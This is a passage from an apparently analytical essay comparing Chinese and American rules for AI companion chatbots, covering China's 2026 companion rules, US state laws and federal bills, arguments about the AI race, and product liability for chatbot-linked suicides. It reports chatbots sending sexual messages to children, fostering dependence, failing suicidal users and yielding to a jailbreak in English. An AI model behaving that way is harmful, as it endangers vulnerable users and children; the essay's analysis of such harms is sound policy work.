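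Companies in both countries have business reasons to keep users talking. Sofi argues that emotionally responsive chatbots are most valuable to a company when people use them for long sessions and come to depend on them. MiniMax's Talkie sells advertising, subscriptions and collectible character cards, according to KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom*. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, together brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024.

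### Chinese rules before July 2026

China regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and AI-generated media in January 2023. Under both sets of rules, companies whose algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilize people must file those algorithms with regulators, as the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The generative AI measures followed on 15 August 2023 and cover chatbots offered to the public. They make companies responsible for training data, the content of answers and handling users' complaints. They also include a vague requirement to combat addiction, but Singer and Sheehan found no details or later enforcement.

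In 2024, TC260, the committee that writes technical standards for the CAC, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which sets out what companies need to test to pass the required safety assessment. The standard lists 31 safety issues, most of them about political content, discrimination, business secrets or other people's rights. Harm to people's health is on the list, but the sample questions on health omit suicide.

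A chatbot could pass this assessment and still handle suicidal users badly. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and recommends at least 20 on health. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. At these minimums, about ten of the questions drawn would be about health. The chatbot could fail all ten and still pass if it did well on the rest.

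If these rules made Chinese chatbots safer for suicidal users, they probably did so indirectly. A company that risks punishment for a forbidden political answer may train its model to be careful with every sensitive subject. That could explain why the chatbots in the China Media Project's test suggested hotlines so quickly, but companies worried about their reputations might have trained them the same way.

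Emotional dependence received more attention in September 2025, when the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 named addiction to human-like AI products as a risk. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited the Character.AI case, and they think the attention to that case led the standards body to include the risk. If so, American deaths helped bring about the Chinese safeguards, and someone who compares the two countries without checking the dates could get cause and effect backwards.

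### The companion rules

The CAC published a draft of the companion rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

They apply to services in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, factual questions, work assistants, education and research fall outside them, unless the service also involves such interaction. According to City-Yuwa's translation of the final text (2026), the main duties are these:

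1. Before launch, the company assesses the service's safety and sends a report to the provincial internet regulator. It does so again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.
2. At registration, the user gives their age and other necessary information, such as a guardian or emergency contact.
3. After every two hours of continuous use, the service reminds the user to watch the time. If the user shows signs of dependence, it also reminds them that they are talking to AI.
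4. If the user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot responds with calming words and encourages them to seek help.
5. If the user clearly shows signs of attempting suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the company intervenes and promptly contacts the guardian or emergency contact.

Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other companion service. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

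China's rules for AI companions require the two-hour reminder for all users, although Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describe it as a measure for users who seem dependent. Because the reminder applies to everyone, a company needs only a timer and doesn't have to judge anyone's state of mind.

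The duties that depend on emotional interaction are harder to apply because a user might ask Doubao for help with a spreadsheet and an hour later talk about a divorce. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed a test while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if the system was doing at least two of three things: detecting emotions, using the results to change its answers, and replying in a structured, empathetic style. A test like this could bring a general chatbot under the rules during part of a conversation.

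The final version is easier on companies than the December 2025 draft in most respects, but stricter about children.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like services that interact emotionally with people | Only those offering continuing emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
| A user who speaks of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company provides suitable help |
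| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent under 14 for other companion services |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Risk warnings and help when they ask for it |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | No amounts | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000) |

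The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, suggests that the CAC dropped requirements that would have been hard for companies to meet at scale. One was human takeover, which also had a safety problem. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that it could make a crisis worse if another person suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private.

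Even the largest fine is trivial for ByteDance, so a regulator's power to suspend registrations or shut down a service is a much stronger reason to comply. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their assessments, and must refuse or remove those that break the rules.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the rules define vulnerable users too simply, and propose taking a person's mental state into account. This matters because several of the best-documented victims were adults. Ms. A, the American patient who thought she could reach her dead brother, was 26, so a ban on virtual partners for minors would not have helped her. The duty to calm users in extreme distress might have helped if the chatbot had detected her condition.

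### American state laws and the federal inquiry

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to direct people at risk of suicide to crisis services. New York also requires companies to remind users every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. California requires them to suggest a break every three hours, but only to users they know are minors.

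Neither state requires companies to submit a safety assessment before launch or to contact a user's family in a crisis. *What to Know About China's First AI Companion Rules* (Feng, 2026) contrasts the Chinese focus on emotional dependence itself with the American approach. Companies in California have more freedom to choose their own safeguards but risk lawsuits from injured users.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chatbots and children, open since September 2025, imposes no safeguards, though companies may improve their products while a regulator is watching. Lawsuits can also prompt improvements. Character.AI barred minors from its platform in October 2025, before either state law was in force, and Sofi attributes its safety changes to pressure from lawsuits.

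Setzer and Raine both died before either country had any of these companion laws. So any legal explanation for the difference in those years must rely on China's older content rules, which barely dealt with suicide, or on general laws such as the limits on children's screen time.

### Before and after 15 July 2026

The start of the companion rules offers a chance to measure their effect, because several of the largest chatbots changed at almost the same time. Tencent removed the companion feature from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created characters on 10 July, and ByteDance closed Doubao's custom characters on 15 July. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance told users it was adjusting the product's functions.

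The rules allow virtual partners for adults if companies add the required safeguards, but the companies withdrew these features from everyone. Given the timing, the rules almost certainly prompted the withdrawal. Uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction may have made removing the features from a general chatbot easier than adding the safeguards.

Many Chinese users were devastated to lose their AI companions. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and others urged people to call the authorities.

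A woman surnamed Chen had used recordings of her former boyfriend's voice to model a Doubao character on him. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages in about eight months, or nearly 150 a day. She told Sixth Tone that the chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). When the feature closed, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights and paid for a similar character on another platform.

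Accounts like these confirm that some adults in China had become deeply attached to chatbots. Ending a harmful relationship abruptly can also cause distress. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, wants companies to let users save their memories, move their characters and mourn.

Researchers don't yet know whether the rules have reduced serious harm. They can't find out by counting publicly known deaths, because no chatbot death in China was publicly known before July, so the count could not have fallen. They need to measure something that happens more often, such as hospital visits for self-harm or the crisis alerts that companies now have to act on. Alerts would be hard to use alone, since the new rules may lead companies to detect more crises even if the number of crises stays the same.

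Several other things make a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable:

- **Users moved elsewhere.** Doubao directed people to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. Other chatbots reported an influx of users and began checking identity documents.
- **Companies had warning.** The draft came out more than six months before the rules took effect, so some changes probably came earlier.
- **The features had other uses.** China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) notes that people also used them to learn languages and write stories. A fall in Doubao's use therefore isn't an equal fall in emotional use.
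- **Schools were closing for the summer.** Students have more free time in late July than in June, whatever the law says.

A comparison group would deal with some of these problems. Suppose hospital visits for self-harm fell from 100 to 80 per million among former users of Doubao's characters, and from 50 to 45 per million among people who had used only its ordinary chatbot. The second group's rate fell by 10%, and the same trend would have brought the first group's rate down to 90, so the withdrawal might account for the remaining drop from 90 to 80. This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, which researchers could check with data from before the draft.

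The ban on virtual partners for minors allows an even better comparison. Apps that still have these characters may offer them only to users 18 or older, and people a few months on either side of their 18th birthday are otherwise much alike. If distress from chatbot use rose sharply at 18, that would be good evidence that the ban was protecting minors. Apps would need reliable age checks, because a 17-year-old who claims to be 20 would be counted as an adult.

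### One company in two markets

Comparing products from the same company under different laws keeps its engineers, owners and finances roughly constant. MiniMax's companion apps are the most promising pair. Xingye serves mainland China and so falls under the companion rules, while Talkie serves other countries and is especially popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to reach foreign providers, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* interprets the draft as excluding products aimed at users overseas.

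On 26 November 2026 Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide. Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026) reports that Apple removed it over alleged pornographic content and that MiniMax did not answer Caixin's request for comment. Reuters had reported that Talkie's characters sent sexual and abusive messages to children, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Talkie carried an 18+ rating in the app stores but let users state their own age. In some countries its terms barred only children under 14.

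This looks like evidence that Chinese law makes a Chinese company behave better at home. The company's history offers some support, because MiniMax had a similar problem in China when the rules were weaker. In April 2023, before the generative AI measures existed, it removed its Chinese companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content. Its product manager said 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with characters they created.

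However, nobody has shown that Xingye is now safer than Talkie. The Zhumengdao case shows that a Chinese app could still send sexual messages to children in 2025, almost two years after the generative AI measures took effect. Talkie's removal might be due to closer scrutiny by foreign journalists, or to Apple's own standards, as much as to worse behavior.

Researchers could compare the two apps fairly cheaply by using test accounts with the same stated ages, as suggested earlier for companion apps in general. They would also have to record which model each app used. If Talkie ran on a different model, or if its users had created more sexual characters, the difference in results might not be due to the law.

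ByteDance runs two versions of its video app, Douyin in China and TikTok abroad. In 2021 it limited children under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin. In 2023 it gave TikTok users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which teenagers could extend by entering a passcode. ByteDance was evidently able to build stricter controls, and it used them where the government was pressing for them.

The comparison is less informative about chatbots, because watching videos is very different from confiding in an AI companion. It also measures the safeguards rather than the harm they prevent. And since January 2026 a joint venture under American control has run TikTok in the United States, so the two apps no longer have quite the same owner.

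### One model in two languages

Testing a single model in Chinese and English removes differences in ownership and most differences in design. In the small test described earlier, a jailbreak worked on two Chinese chatbots in English but failed in Chinese. Even if a larger test confirmed this, it would not show that the law caused the difference, because a company's customers, like Chinese regulators, care most about answers in Chinese.

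Researchers should first check that a model understands the English and Chinese versions of a conversation equally well, because it may have more training data in one language. Testing American models in both languages would then show how large a gap between languages can come from a focus on the home market. If Chinese models showed a much larger gap, and mainly on subjects that Chinese regulators test, Chinese law would be a more likely cause.

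### Motives other than safety

A CAC official cited by CGTN (2026) gave national security, the mental well-being of minors, data security and bias as reasons for China's companion rules. The rules forbid content that endangers the state, violates socialist core values or encourages suicide. They also promote the industry by encouraging companion services for children, elderly people and others who need support.

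Many users suspect that the government also wants more babies. China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, and its birthrate reached a record low. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that the authorities ban any virtual app that keeps women too absorbed to have children.

Matt Sheehan, one of the researchers who analyzed the draft, thinks marriage is part of the motive. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials dislike the idea that chatbot relationships could take many people "out of the marriage market", according to ChinaTechNews' *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026). He imagined 15 million Chinese women having no children because they said their partner was a chatbot. He added that officials also fear addiction, dependence and other social problems.

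The text only partly supports this theory. A government concerned mainly with births would have more reason to ban virtual partners for adults than for 13-year-olds, yet the outright ban covers only minors. But the rules also forbid flattering users of any age to the point that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. This restriction could help both mental health and the marriage rate.

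The companion rules could save lives even if the motive behind them was demographic. But that motive may affect which parts regulators enforce. If they focus mostly on romantic characters, they could reduce the number of AI boyfriends while doing little about general chatbots that reassure patients who have stopped taking their medicine.

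## Using the comparison in arguments about regulation

American politicians and companies often bring up China when they argue about AI regulation. Some warn that new rules would let China take the lead, while others point out that China has strict rules and competes anyway. Some people want to copy China's protections for children, and others suspect that talk of a race mainly helps companies avoid scrutiny. People tend to make these arguments about regulation in general, but each argument works much better for some rules than for others.

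### American rules would hand China the lead

1. The United States and China are racing toward the same goal, and coming second would be very costly.
2. The American lead is small enough for regulation to erase.
3. The proposed rule would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.
4. The United States should therefore reject the rule.

President Donald Trump cited competition with China in arguing against state AI laws in December 2025. Without a single federal standard, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (quoted in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*). When he signed an executive order on the subject, he complained that companies could not go to 50 different authorities for approval and said that Xi Jinping faced no similar restraints, according to the Missoula Current. Senator Ted Cruz, who stood beside him, said that whichever country wins the race, "the values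 of that country will affect all of AI" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A spokesman for an industry-funded political committee also warned that a patchwork of state rules would slow America down, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order can't repeal them. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband money to states that have them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The Justice Department has since joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado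 AI law* (2026).

Colorado's law is a poor example of a rule that slows frontier research. It concerns discrimination by AI systems, and a company that found it burdensome could still train a more capable model. Following many different state laws is a real burden, since 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. But Trump's order calls this a problem "particularly for start-ups", and a few very large companies build most frontier models. State laws could therefore keep small companies out of the market without changing the US lead over China.

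Trump's complaint about 50 authorities is a reason to have one set of rules, but it doesn't justify weak ones. China has a single national regulator, and its rules on AI companions are stricter than those of California or New York.

New York's pause on data centers is a better test because frontier research needs computing power. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state permits for new large data centers for up to a year while regulators write standards for energy and water use. Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards" (Bennett, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*, 2026). Adam Thierer made a similar case in the R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026).

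Trump criticized the pause too, but he predicted that the jobs and tax revenue would go to other states. WSKG's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026) quotes his post and gives the pause's threshold as 50 megawatts. If he is right, New York loses investment but the country keeps most of the computing power. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, reports that the state had not attracted the biggest data centers, although at least 30 large ones were in development.

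As a hypothetical example, suppose New York would have hosted 4% of the data center capacity that the United States adds in a year, and three quarters of that is built in other states instead. The country would lose 1% of a year's construction, or about four days' worth. The loss would be much greater if the dozen or so states where lawmakers have proposed similar pauses all adopted them, because developers would have fewer other states to build in.

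Trump's order also leaves room for such rules. He told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. They also may not propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. These exemptions apply only to the proposed federal law, not to the task force's lawsuits.

Most broad tests put the American lead over China at roughly four to nine months. In clips played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially". If they are right, a rule that set the country back a few days would still leave it well ahead. A four-month lead would be easier to lose, but a rule would still have to slow research substantially to erase it.

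Both of Brookings' guests rejected "race" as a description of AI development in the United States and China. Kyle Chan said American developers focus on artificial general intelligence, while China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes a similar account that a Chinese academic gave at a meeting in Tokyo. The difference is one of emphasis, because some leading Chinese developers say they want general intelligence too.

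The argument can still hold if the two countries have different goals, but the difference changes which rules matter. If putting AI to use is the more important contest, a poorly designed state law on AI in hospitals could set the country back more than a short delay at a frontier developer.

### China regulates AI and still competes

1. China imposes strict rules on its AI companies.
2. Those companies still compete with American ones.
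3. Similar rules would not cost American companies more.
4. The United States can therefore afford such rules.

Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, comes close to this argument. He writes that Chinese leaders have put considerable effort into governing AI and that Chinese technology has kept advancing. He concludes that the two countries should cooperate.

Estimates of what Chinese rules cost companies are lacking. Sofi hoped that the companion rules would reveal the cost of compliance. So far, the visible burdens are that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled features and that companies must pass a government review before release, according to ChinaTechNews. Losing a popular feature probably costs a company far more than the largest fine.

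The companion rules also do little to restrict frontier development, since a Chinese company can train the largest model its chips allow without triggering them. China's example therefore supports the claim that a country can regulate consumer chatbots strictly and still have a strong AI industry, but it doesn't show that a country could limit the training of new models and keep up.

An opponent of regulation could also blame China's rules for part of its lag, though their effect would be hard to separate from that of American export controls.

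The same rule could also cost companies more in the United States than in China. If a US company had to record every crisis its chatbot detected, a grieving family's lawyer could demand those records in a lawsuit, which a Chinese company has less reason to fear.

### China protects children better

1. Chinese rules protect children better than American laws do.
2. The same measures would work in the United States and be lawful there.
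3. The United States should therefore adopt them.

Few writers go that far. Feng argues that the Chinese rules reveal a gap in American regulation. Sofi, writing about the December 2025 draft, thinks the United States could borrow several mechanisms from the rules but should not copy them wholesale.

The Chinese rules are stricter on paper, but their effect on children is unknown, so the claim that they protect children better is unproven. Lawmakers don't need that evidence to adopt a sensible measure, since they could test it on American products, but they need to know what each measure depends on.

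| Chinese measure | What it depends on | Prospects in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder after two hours of use | A timer | Good, since California already requires something similar for known minors |
| Help for a user in crisis | Detecting the crisis | Good for clear emergencies |
| Separate consent for using sensitive data | Privacy law | Good |
| Contacting a guardian or emergency contact | Collecting contact details | Doubtful for adults who don't want their relatives to know |
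| No virtual partners for minors | Reliable age checks | Uncertain, because companies could challenge it as a limit on speech |
| No content that violates socialist core values | Censorship | Almost none |
| Broad power to shut down a service | A government that courts seldom restrain | Poor without judicial review |

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control speech. Sofi notes that product safety rules generally survive legal challenges, but that a rule about how a chatbot must respond to particular content might not. For example, a state could have trouble defending a ban on empathetic chatbot replies to distressed users. Sofi cites a 2024 appeals court ruling against parts of a California law that made platforms assess and restrict content for children. The law on chatbots is unsettled, and in the Garcia case the judge refused at an early stage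 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

Age checks raise a separate problem, because a company can't identify minors without also checking adults. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The Court may not accept age checks as readily for chatbots, where most conversations are lawful for people of any age.

Sofi suggests that a state could avoid these problems by protecting companies from some lawsuits if they voluntarily add usage reminders. It could also require companies that collect years of intimate conversations to act in the user's interest, as financial advisers must. This would stop them from using those conversations to make a chatbot more manipulative.

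Chinese officials and commentators also use American cases, such as the one against Character.AI. In September 2025 the CAC published its safety framework in both Chinese and English, which Thorbecke took as a sign that it wanted foreign readers. She inferred from the framework's warning about emotional dependence that officials were either following American headlines or seeing similar problems at home.

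Used this way, the American deaths are a warning about what chatbots can do. This use of the comparison is sound because it doesn't require showing that Chinese users are safer. American lawmakers could likewise treat the sexual messages that Zhumengdao's characters sent to children as a warning.

### Talk of a race lets companies avoid scrutiny

1. AI companies benefit from weak rules.
2. They and their allies cite China even against rules that have little to do with the rivalry.
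3. Lawmakers should therefore not accept the race as a reason to leave companies alone.

Thorbecke argues that the race gives companies an excuse to "dodge scrutiny". R. David Edelman, a former White House official and Brookings' other guest, called it "a rationalization of policy" in the United States, though he thought it had deeper roots in China. Kulacki writes that the heads of American technology companies "don't want to be governed". The argument also has supporters on the right. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the federal override "AI Amnesty" in a message quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

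There is good evidence that companies wanted the override. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* describes months of lobbying by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of the industry-funded political committee, told TechCrunch that he supported an override even without new federal consumer protections for AI. He considers existing laws on fraud and product liability sufficient.

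But a self-interested argument can still be correct. The best reply is that being behind would be dangerous whatever the companies' motives. AI can help attack computer networks, and Kimi K3 has already completed a simulated attack on a company's network. Chinese chatbots also reflect state censorship, which gives some basis to Cruz's worry about values. Edelman himself said the United States needs to stay at the technological frontier "without question".

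Some American policies also show that the rivalry with China is more than an excuse to oppose regulation. The government uses the rivalry to justify export controls, which reduce American chip companies' sales. A politician who supports those controls but cites China in opposing a state AI law may be wrong about the law, but is not simply siding with companies.

This reply applies only to rules that would restrict research affecting the balance of power, so it doesn't count against a rule banning sexual messages to children. The rivalry can also justify more scrutiny, since a dangerous model could harm Americans regardless of who built it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials dismissed concerns about AI and national security until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

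### The federal bills and the talks with China

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law for frontier AI. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the override. Bullock considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful overall.

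According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the override over the next seven weeks and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act in July. By December, Trahan had a revised version and Congress had two other serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

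| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

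The warning about losing to China applies most strongly to the SAFE AI Act, because the bill could directly slow frontier research. If a limit slowed American progress by 25% for a year, the country would lose three months of progress, a large part of its lead. Chinese developers might slow down too, since they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much. Supporters of the limit need to argue that preventing the danger justifies that risk. They can't rely on China's example, because China's chatbot rules don't limit how fast capabilities grow.

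The MONITOR Act would delay releases but not necessarily slow research inside a company. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the administration already accepts some delay in releases despite the rivalry with China.

These bills would do less about the harms that prompted this comparison. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A person who dies after talking to a chatbot is a user rather than a third party, so that provision might not help the family.

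The administration prefers agreements with companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach as an alternative to regulation. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors and have further deadlines in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Anyone who suspects the companies of avoiding scrutiny will want to know whether the auditors publish their findings and what happens to a company that ignores them.

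Talks with China could weaken the objection that American rules slow only American companies. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported that month. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to a December column by Thorbecke. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

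None of this yet commits China to slow down. If both countries accepted the same limit on frontier research and each could verify that the other was complying, the limit would be much less likely to change who leads. Rules that protect chatbot users don't need such an agreement.

### Applying the arguments to a crisis rule

Suppose a state required chatbots to intervene when a user shows clear signs of planning suicide. The chatbot would have to withhold information about methods, give a crisis line number and offer to connect the user with a trained person.

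The company would first need to detect the crisis. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and the company's software catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about one alert in twelve would be real. Showing a hotline number to users flagged by mistake does little harm, but calling their parents or the police could do a lot.

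The rule would have almost no effect on the United States' lead over China, because it wouldn't limit the training of any model and would cost little compared with spending on AI infrastructure. If all 12 million American conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025 were crises, there would be about 131 million alerts at the rates above. Paying a trained person $20 to handle each one would cost $2.6 billion a year. That estimate is high, since most users would probably decline the offer, but it is only about 0.3% of the trillion dollars that Chan expects the United States to spend on data centers and other computing infrastructure in 2027. The rule could seriously burden a small companion app, and the state might exempt small companies from the staffing requirement.

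The proposed federal override gives the state an awkward choice, because a rule limited to minors would fit the child safety exemption in Trump's order, but one that also protected adults might not.

China's companion rules require companies to help users in crisis, and Chinese companies continue to compete. But the CAC dropped the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation. China's experience therefore supports requiring companies to provide help more than it supports requiring them to provide a trained person. Nor can we infer the cost of crisis intervention from the companies' withdrawal of companion features, because they had to prepare for all the rules at once.

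The state could adopt China's duty to help without the requirement to contact a guardian or emergency contact or any control over political content. Requiring a hotline number is easier to defend under the First Amendment than dictating the tone of a whole conversation. Offering to connect the user with a human would also be safer than having one take over without warning.

The rule should also set a standard for detection. Otherwise, a company could comply by looking for a short list of words and miss many of the people who most need help. Sofi points out that a determined user can phrase distress in ways that avoid a keyword filter, and several tests found that chatbots handled hints worse than open statements.

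**Avoiding scrutiny.** A company that opposed this rule by citing China would have a weak case, because the rule has little effect on frontier research. Its objections about false alarms, privacy or free speech would deserve an answer. Leamer prefers to deal with problems in court, which is a serious alternative for many harms because a court can order a company to repay a customer it has cheated. Lawsuits are much less suitable here because the user may already be dead when the family sues.

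## Using the comparison to assign responsibility to developers

Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI over her daughter Alice's suicide, compared chatbots to cars in a statement quoted in 华侨网's *加拿大母亲控诉AI“害死”24岁女儿！ChatGPT被告上法庭* (2026). The first cars had no seat belts, she said, and people added them later to save lives. She is prepared to hold OpenAI responsible if it won't add a "seat belt" to its product.

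The avoidability argument applies this reasoning to China. If a comparable Chinese chatbot avoids a harm, then the harm was avoidable, and the American developer whose chatbot caused it is at fault. Each step can fail. The lack of reported deaths in China doesn't show that Chinese chatbots avoid the harm. Even if one did, its design might not have been available when the American developer needed it. And a developer may not be to blame for an avoidable harm it had no reason to expect.

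### Causation, blame and liability

A developer is causally responsible for a death if a different design would have prevented it. Moral responsibility also requires that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and could have taken reasonable steps to reduce it. Legal responsibility means a court can make the developer pay damages or change its product.

A company can be morally responsible without being legally responsible. Yu and Hutson found that outcomes in American federal courts depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing laws recognize. Some laws make even a careful manufacturer pay, so a company can also be legally responsible without being morally responsible.

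Statistics can show that a design costs lives without showing that it caused a particular death. Suppose a chatbot leads to *r* deaths per million users, and a safer design would lead to *s*:

share of deaths that the safer design would have prevented = 1 − s/r

If the safer design cut deaths from 10 to 6 per million, it would prevent 40% of them. That would be a good reason to adopt it, but a family in a civil suit usually has to show that the design would more likely than not have saved their relative. Without other evidence, the design would have to cut deaths by more than half to meet that standard. A chat log can provide stronger evidence, for example if it shows that the victim asked for a method and the chatbot supplied it.

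### Design defects in American law

A product has a *design defect* if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even when the manufacturer builds it exactly as planned. American courts use two main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, they ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a practical change that would have reduced the danger without making the product worse overall.

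Adam Raine's parents rely on what an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California, where they sued, allows either that test or one that weighs a design's benefits against its risks. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. Families in both states may therefore win without identifying a safer chatbot, though jurors may expect more of ChatGPT if they learn that its rivals did better.

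Under strict product liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the idea to Justice Roger Traynor of California. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, he argued that manufacturers can guard against dangers the public cannot, and can insure against the cost of injuries.

Plaintiffs can also sue for negligence, which does require carelessness. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. An AI company likewise can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals were equally unsafe.

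### A Chinese chatbot as the safer design

In a state that requires proof of an alternative design, a family that cites Doubao as the alternative would have to show that it handled the same risk better, that people used it in the same way, and that its design was feasible at the time and no worse overall.

To show that Doubao handled the same risk better, the family would need tests that resemble the victim's own conversations in length and subject.

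OpenAI could reasonably object to a comparison of death counts if more of its users are ill when they confide in a chatbot. That objection mostly doesn't apply to an experiment that gives both chatbots the same messages. A victim's vulnerability also doesn't excuse the company. American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for the full injury even if a healthier person would have suffered less, and any company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be ill.

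Timing is a problem for several of the known cases. Raine died in April 2025, five months before the China Media Project tested its three chatbots. Until recently, Doubao would also have been a poor example of a safer design for medical advice. According to 财富中文网's *字节的流量逻辑，为何在豆包这里失效了* (2026), it used to answer medical questions confidently and without a disclaimer, and its replies described other chatbots' warnings as long-winded. It began adding warnings to answers about medicine, law, investment and psychology around June 2026, after Bowen Wan's death that February. Her parents could still argue that such warnings were feasible, because an alternative design doesn't have to have been on sale at the time.

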